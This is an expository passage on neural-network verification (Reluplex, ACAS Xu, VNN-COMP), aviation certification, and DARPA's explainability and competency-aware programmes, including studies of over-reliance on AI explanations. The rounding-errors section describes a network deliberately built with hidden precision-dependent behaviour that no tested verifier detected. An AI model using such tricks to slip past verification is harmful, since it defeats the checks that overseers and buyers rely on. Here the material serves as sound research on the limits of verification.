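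Julian and colleagues could compare their first network with the table at all 120 million points, which is far more thorough than most tests. But a real encounter almost always falls between the points, where the comparison guarantees nothing about the network's output. They suggested formal verification as a way to provide guarantees there.

### One property in words and symbols

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties on a version with 300 hidden units in each network. One property says that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In this version the advisory with the lowest score wins, so in symbols the property is:

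```
if    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
and   -0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
and   ψ ≥ 3.10
and   v_own ≥ 980
and   v_int ≥ 960
then  score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores
```

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction in radians from straight ahead, ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds are in feet per second. Two aircraft on opposite headings have a ψ of about 3.14, so this intruder is coming almost straight at the aircraft.

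The program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input within these ranges for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds one, the property is false and the developers have an example of the failure. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the ranges.

### Splitting cases only when necessary

A hidden unit, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. If the state of every unit were fixed, Reluplex could reduce the whole network to linear equations and solve them quickly with a standard technique called the simplex method. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits.

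Reluplex tries to avoid working through them. A network with one input and two hidden units, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows how:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
output = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex treats the values entering and leaving a unit as separate quantities and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It starts with every value at 0, then raises the output to 0.5, which requires h1 to be 0.5 as well. The value entering the first unit is still 0, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 too, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex has found an answer without considering separate cases.

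To prove that no such input exists, it needs bounds. Suppose x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The table shows the range of each quantity before and after splitting the problem into two cases.

| Case | x | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit on | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
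| First unit off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Without a split, the upper bound is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because it allows h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, which no value of x can produce. Splitting on the first unit also determines the state of the second, and the output stays at or below 1 in both cases, so one split is enough to prove the property.

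On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after trying five times to make its two values agree. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

They also proved that no method is likely to be fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed exception is easy to check, by running it through the network, but that finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. The proof converts a well-known puzzle into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one hidden unit can test one condition:

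```
y = 1 - max(0, 1 - (a + b + c))
```

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can then reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that. Individual networks can still be much easier to verify than the worst case.

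### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The table gives seven of the ten properties. Each time is the total for all the networks in its row and excludes checks that ran out of time.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
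| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 | 11 |

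Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for one network, in 6 to 50 hours. Overall it completed 130 proofs and 36 refutations in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five checks.

Most of the refutations exposed a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. The refutation in the last row exposed a real fault in the network, an input for which its output differed from the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining would invalidate the old proofs, but rerunning them takes only computing time, whereas road-testing a retrained driving network means driving the test miles again.

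Reluplex can also rule out adversarial examples near a given input. For one input, it proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any of the five values would alter the advisory, but it found one within 0.05 that did. This proof is stronger evidence of robustness than the failed attacks on the repaired Go programs.

Verification has since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 checks on the same networks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three programs settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. Two researchers created one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write it. It came second in the competition overall.

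### From single advisories to whole encounters

The head-on property shows how little a single property may guarantee. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, so the network's advice is reasonable but comes too late. Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them.

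Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this larger system. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks could receive only a limited number of inputs. Then they started from every possible near mid-air collision (passing within 500 feet with no vertical separation) and worked backwards one second at a time. If any path led back to a point where the aircraft were still out of each other's range, the system could fail.

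The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same way without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. Proofs about single advisories had missed these serious faults. The networks were an early prototype, so the failures don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe.

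Ordinary simulation had trouble finding some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 on average when their altitudes were converging, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed the collisions that the backward search found at more extreme speeds.

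Bak and Tran also used the same method to prove safety under narrower conditions. They limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs avoids every near mid-air collision under their assumptions. This guarantee is much more useful than the ten original properties, though few aircraft could operate within that speed range.

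### Size

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. The difficulty of a proof also depends on how much the input may vary. Some questions about that classifier allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

The competition's hardest image tests show how much accuracy a network can lose in exchange for a guarantee. The tests used networks trained specifically to make verification easier. One classified 83.5 per cent of small pictures correctly, and for 66.0 per cent of the pictures a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, classified only 57.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and had proofs for 35.5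 per cent. The best verifier settled 38 of 60 selected problems, many of them deliberately hard.

Language models use transformers, which contain more kinds of calculation than the simple networks above and are harder to analyse. The competition includes two image transformers that their designers had to make unusually small, with about 70,000 parameters each. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 2 million times as many. Faster verifiers will narrow the gap, but proving a useful property of an entire modern language model is far beyond anything in the competition.

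One group of problems in the competition involves language, but it requires verifying only a small network that runs on a language model's output, not the language model itself. The language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. Researchers generate variations of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover a rewording that the language model maps to a point outside the box.

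### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a verifier with no limits can only prove a property that someone has specified. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation in a few lines. A camera delivers millions of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself recognise pedestrians, so the car would hardly need a neural network to do it.

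Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that every image close enough to a given photograph gets the same label. Small adversarial changes to that photograph therefore cannot change its label, but the label may be wrong, and the proof does not cover photographs of other pedestrians.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one set of competition problems, this generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether the network being verified estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can produce within a given range of these inputs. Such a range describes the task much better than a limit on pixel changes. However, as with a simulator, the guarantee covers only what the generator can produce.

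### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. At 32-bit precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. The result is 1 if the computer subtracts first or uses 64-bit precision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a sum of this kind in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network read 98.11 per cent of digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. None of the verifiers they tested detected the hidden behaviour. This attack requires someone to sabotage the network, so it matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. But rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*,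 found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for one such network.

Szász and colleagues expect that reliable proofs will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, including its precision and the order of its calculations. These assumptions are easier to satisfy on an aircraft computer with fixed hardware and software than in a data centre that divides its work among many processors.

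A verifier is also a program and can have faults. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although a late bug in one new program caused most of these errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that others can check, so users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

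### Aviation certification in 2026

Aviation authorities are developing rules that use proof as one kind of evidence among several. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a framework called learning assurance. Under this framework, developers provide evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained network's behaviour, to make up for what traceability and structural coverage cannot show. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA extended this guidance to systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal guidance.

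The main industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on the subject since 2019. Its first product, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a standard for machine learning in safety-critical systems would need. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE plans to publish some supporting information later, in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

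Industry is already trying out formal verification on modest tasks. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties to check include whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings vary slightly, and whether it moves in the right direction when they change. Seven programs settled all 62 checks. For small networks with meaningful inputs, proof is becoming a practical part of the evidence for certification. But *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists seeing in poor visibility among the problems for which aviation most wants machine learning, and properties are hardest to specify for that kind of problem.

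### Building systems that are easier to prove safe

Reluplex tries to prove properties of a finished network. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, wants developers to plan for proof from the start. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*, DARPA invited proposals on 10 February 2026 for a programme called Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). The programme aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The resulting systems would be hybrids of the kind JASON recommended in 2017.

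Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* explains that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its adoption for critical military tasks. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines the programme's goal of assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted logical building blocks. Participants will first develop methods. They will then build a library of parts that developers can combine, as Tel Aviv University's *DARPA (DSO) Disruption Opportunity* describes. DARPA (2026) planned to start the first phase, a feasibility study, on 22 June 2026.

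A logical proof can show that a conclusion follows from the facts supplied. If one of those facts, such as the presence of a pedestrian, comes from a neural network, the conclusion is only as reliable as the network. CLARA's approach should therefore help more with errors in reasoning than with errors in perception.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could check each plan that a large network proposes before anyone carries it out, so the proof would not have to cover every weight in the network.

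Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of this approach, with the equations of motion as the world model, the 500-foot limit as the specification, and the backward search as the verifier. The approach is demanding, because even with only two aircraft, they had to assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a model of the world, and Dickson argued that for the most serious dangers, nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A verifier would need a detailed model of the human body, for instance, to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

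Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied in 2025 that the guarantees were never meant to be absolute, and that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. A cautious model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. Engineers similarly design a wing for the worst gust they expect, without predicting each gust. This is a good answer for a power grid or a factory, where engineers know the main hazards and can limit them. It is less convincing for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond or an agreed formula for harm. Vibecheck's success suggests that AI can make verifiers easier to build, but developers would still need the world model and the specification.

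## DARPA's explainable AI programme: did explanations help users?

Formal verification requires an exactly stated property. Explanations can be used without one, because a person learns why a system acted and judges whether the reason is good enough. DARPA funded a large programme on this approach, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021 according to XAITK, the website for its software tools. People in the programme's experiments preferred systems with explanations, but the explanations improved their decisions only on some tasks. Other studies have found that explanations often make people more willing to follow a system's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

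### What DARPA asked for in 2016

DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes two people who would need explanations. An intelligence analyst has to pick out the false alarms among recommendations from software that searches large collections of data. A test operator tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how and when to use it on future missions. Conditions in the field often differ from the original specification, and commanders may want to use the system for missions that its designers never considered. DARPA expected explanations to help the operator judge such cases.

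Gunning's briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed what users should be able to learn: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) added that these users would be experts in their own field but not in machine learning. An explanation of a single decision can tell users why the system made it, but they need a broader understanding of the system's behaviour to know when it fails. DARPA later funded a separate programme on systems that report their own competence.

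In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that built systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The teams followed three strategies.

Deep explanation changes a neural network, or adds a second one, so that the system produces explanations along with its answers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (Gunning, 2017) gives the example of a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and explains that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. However, a second network can learn to write sentences that suit the picture without learning what the first network relied on. The sentence about the red spot would be true even if the first network had relied on the tree instead. One team tried to solve this problem by matching individual units in the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that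 the explanation for "bicycle" would come from the network's own activations.

Interpretable models are simple enough for a person to follow directly. One example predicts a patient's risk of dying by adding up separate scores for age, asthma and other factors.

Model induction treats any system as a black box. Researchers vary the input, watch how the output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results.

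### A local approximation worked by hand

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME, a method recently introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple sum to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation is the set of scores that the words or patches get in that sum.

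We can illustrate what LIME computes with the small network from the first section, which warns if the landing gear is up (A) or the flaps are in the wrong position (B). Suppose both faults are present. There are only four versions of the input, and in this example a version's importance halves with each fault removed.

| A | B | Network's output | Importance | Output of LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
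| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

LIME looks for the sum that makes the total error as small as possible:

```
total error = sum over all copies of
              importance * (network's output - LIME's sum)^2

best fit:  LIME's sum = 0.44 + 0.33*A + 0.33*B
```

Each fault therefore scores 0.33, which shows that both count towards the warning. But a sum of this kind can't represent "or", so the scores wrongly imply that lowering the landing gear would reduce the output to 0.78, when it would stay at 1. The scores also depend on how much each copy counts. If all four count equally, each fault scores 0.5, and if the copy with no faults counts for almost nothing, each scores almost 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may not be faithful where a model is highly non-linear, and suggest measuring how well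 it fits and telling the user the result.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of a picture, that matter most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, here the rate at which the output rises with each input value. In the warning network, A affects the output through both hidden units:

```
gradient for A = v1*w1 + v2*w3
               = 1*1 + (-1)*1 = 0
```

The gradient for B is also 0, so the map would be blank. A blank map is accurate, because a slight change to either input leaves the warning on, but it doesn't show the pilot why the warning sounded. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient while both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the second, so each fault scores 0.5. The three methods give the landing gear scores of 0.33, 0 and 0.5. All three scores are calculated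 correctly, but none shows the pilot that either fault alone would set off the warning.

### Two cases where LIME helped

LIME can still expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on web pages from other sources. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. A developer going by held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse program, but people with no expertise in machine learning were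 good at choosing the better one from LIME's explanations.

The researchers also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training pictures stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test was small and had no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations.

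*LIMEtree* (2020) questions the husky explanation because LIME's results depend on the colour used to hide each patch. For instance, covering snow with its average colour produces an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The researchers could check the explanation against 60 further pictures, where the classifier's predictions had also followed the presence of snow, but a user with only the explanation could not.

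### Maps that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change.

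The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same map whatever the researchers did to the weights, and so did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. An engineer could not use such maps to debug a network, because a trained network and a ruined one would produce similar maps.

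With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The resulting networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The maps that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients produced for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, produces similar pictures. People can easily mistake the outline of an object for evidence that the network recognised it.

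The evidence on particular methods is less settled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on pictures designed to contain several objects. The paper still accepts that a useful map must depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

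Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map shows where the important pixels are without showing how the network uses them. Rudin (2018) gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same in one photograph. Researchers who display only the map for the correct answer hide this problem.

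### What DARPA's user studies found

DARPA required the teams to test their explanations on people. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not explain its decisions. The comparison between the first two matters most, because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better model.

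Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises studies with 12,700 participants. About 1,900 worked under a researcher's supervision, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. The table lists the findings beside the programme's main measures.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions |
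| Understanding of the system | In one study, radiologists could predict an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung better than they could diagnose the condition |
| Task performance | Explanations helped only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse |
| Trust | Letting users give a system advice increased trust significantly more than explanations alone |

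Turek adds that explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. If that held generally, it would be what a test operator needs. But the summary gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell how much or how often explanations helped. The result on trust is also hard to interpret, because DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately, and greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

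*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a paper by one of the teams, is more sober. The team found that explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation, and that many systems that seemed to perform well after learning by trial and error were too brittle to lend themselves to explanation.

The programme produced clearer benefits for developers. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used a method designed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on appropriate parts of a picture. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent for images of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent for images of aircraft. Another tool helped people detect classifiers sabotaged with a hidden trigger. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than the automated detectors alone.

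### Following wrong advice

Even an improvement in users' accuracy can hide a safety problem. Suppose a system is right on 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and a user follows its advice 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations then persuade the user to follow it 90 per cent of the time:

```
before:  0.75*0.70 + 0.25*0.30 = 0.60
after:   0.75*0.90 + 0.25*0.10 = 0.70
```

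The user's accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent, but the user now catches only one in ten of the system's errors instead of three in ten. If an organisation relies on human operators to catch those errors, the explanations have weakened that safeguard.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75 per cent of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often, which made them more accurate, but they were no better at overriding wrong advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had designed the experiment so that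 the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the two agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

Explanations written by language models have the same weakness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions and made response times more variable, which could matter in a cockpit.

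People can also underuse good advice, and explanations do not reliably correct that either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, though their confidence had risen. Those who were more confident beforehand were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

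These results fit the wider literature that Mishra and colleagues review. One meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the system is wrong, and with the husky experiment. The difference may depend partly on whether users can check the explanation. Anyone can see that snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, but few people can tell whether a plausible comment about a car's mileage justifies a particular price. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation. Making people think before they accept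 the advice also reduces excessive reliance, but it takes more effort.

### The pneumonia model that researchers could repair

The alternative to explaining a black box is to avoid using one. The best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients.

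A simpler system trained on the same kind of data had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide who should go home would deprive patients with asthma of the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

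The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also receive more intensive treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model from the records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each measurement, plus scores for a few pairs of measurements:

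```
risk score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(heart rate) + ...
             + scores for selected pairs
```

Each function is a graph that a doctor can read. The one for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The graph for asthma immediately showed the old mistake, and the researchers could correct it by setting the asthma score to zero or redrawing the graph. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause.

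This repair is local, like the one to the 787's wing join, but choosing the right correction still takes medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit to a similar model that gives patients with asthma an average risk, and calls this conservative because their true risk may be higher. The data cannot show whether it is, because they come from patients who received the extra care.

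The interpretable model was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues measured the chance that a model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Their model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Neural networks in the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so the interpretable model achieved most of that improvement.

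### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models, and that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which. Even an explanation that always agreed with the model could misdescribe how it works. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record can produce results that correlate with race, so an explanation based on race might match its predictions although the model does not use race.

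Rudin also disputes the usual reason for accepting black boxes, that they are more accurate. DARPA's call included a graph on which accuracy fell as explainability rose, and she pointed out that it was not based on data. DARPA had labelled the explainability axis "notional", but its text called the tension between accuracy and explainability "inherent". In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Interpretable models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

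One reply is that an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. "If the landing gear had been down, the warning would still have sounded" is true of the small network, and anyone can confirm it by running the network again. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an explanation can be valuable without replicating a model's reasoning. The version in the Hastings Center Report, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that approximations can improve users' working understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The user studies offer only mixed support for the claim about accuracy. Using an explanation to justify a decision is risky, because an unfaithful explanation could make a bad decision look well founded.

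One could also reply that careful testing matters more than either kind of understanding. The pneumonia case shows why the choice of test is important. Patients with asthma in the held-out data had also received intensive care, so a model that classified them as low-risk would have scored well. A clinical trial could have exposed the mistake, but only if doctors had sent some of those patients home.

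Rudin's case is weaker for images and language. The pneumonia model works because a doctor can interpret each of its 46 measurements, whereas a single pixel has almost no meaning by itself. Rudin points to vision models that gain some interpretability without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define in vision. DARPA's analysts work largely with pictures and video, so for now they would probably have to rely on explanations of black boxes, or on newer methods that examine a network's internal workings.

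## DARPA's competency-aware programme: machines that say what they can and cannot do

In 2019 DARPA, which was already funding work on explanation, started a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) to develop systems that report how well they are likely to perform in given conditions. Contractors built prototypes, but most of the published evidence comes from their own simulations. Users now make the same demand of language models when they ask how confident the models are. On some sets of questions, the best models' stated confidence matches their accuracy quite closely, but on harder tasks it can be far too high.

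### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy on such nights, and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99 per cent accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. If the second car was right 98 times out of 99, we can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is at least 95 per cent. It is the better choice, provided that its short record is a fair sample of rainy nights.

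DARPA's *CAML* page lists the information a system should have about itself: the abilities it has learned, the conditions in which it learned them, the strategies it uses as a result, and the situations in which those strategies apply. Unlike an explanation of a single decision, a competency statement covers a class of situations, so a commander can use it beforehand to choose between systems or decide how closely to supervise one.

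The call for proposals, as transcribed in DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, justifies the programme by noting that users had to rely on verification and validation to predict a system's competence. The complexity of learning systems and their surroundings had made this "increasingly unrealistic for end users". Soldiers, for example, cannot repeat a test campaign whenever the weather changes.

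DARPA asked contractors to build systems that could remember the conditions they had met and summarise their own behaviour in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The systems would combine these memories and rules into statements that people could understand. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reports that SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts in September and October 2019, worth about $21 million in total. The programme was to consist of three years of research and a final year of demonstrations on military platforms.

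### What the contractors built

BAE Systems delivered the first version of its MindfuL software in 2020. MindfuL monitors another machine-learning system and warns the operator when the surroundings differ from those in training. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives a sample message: the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy, so the operator should consider taking over.

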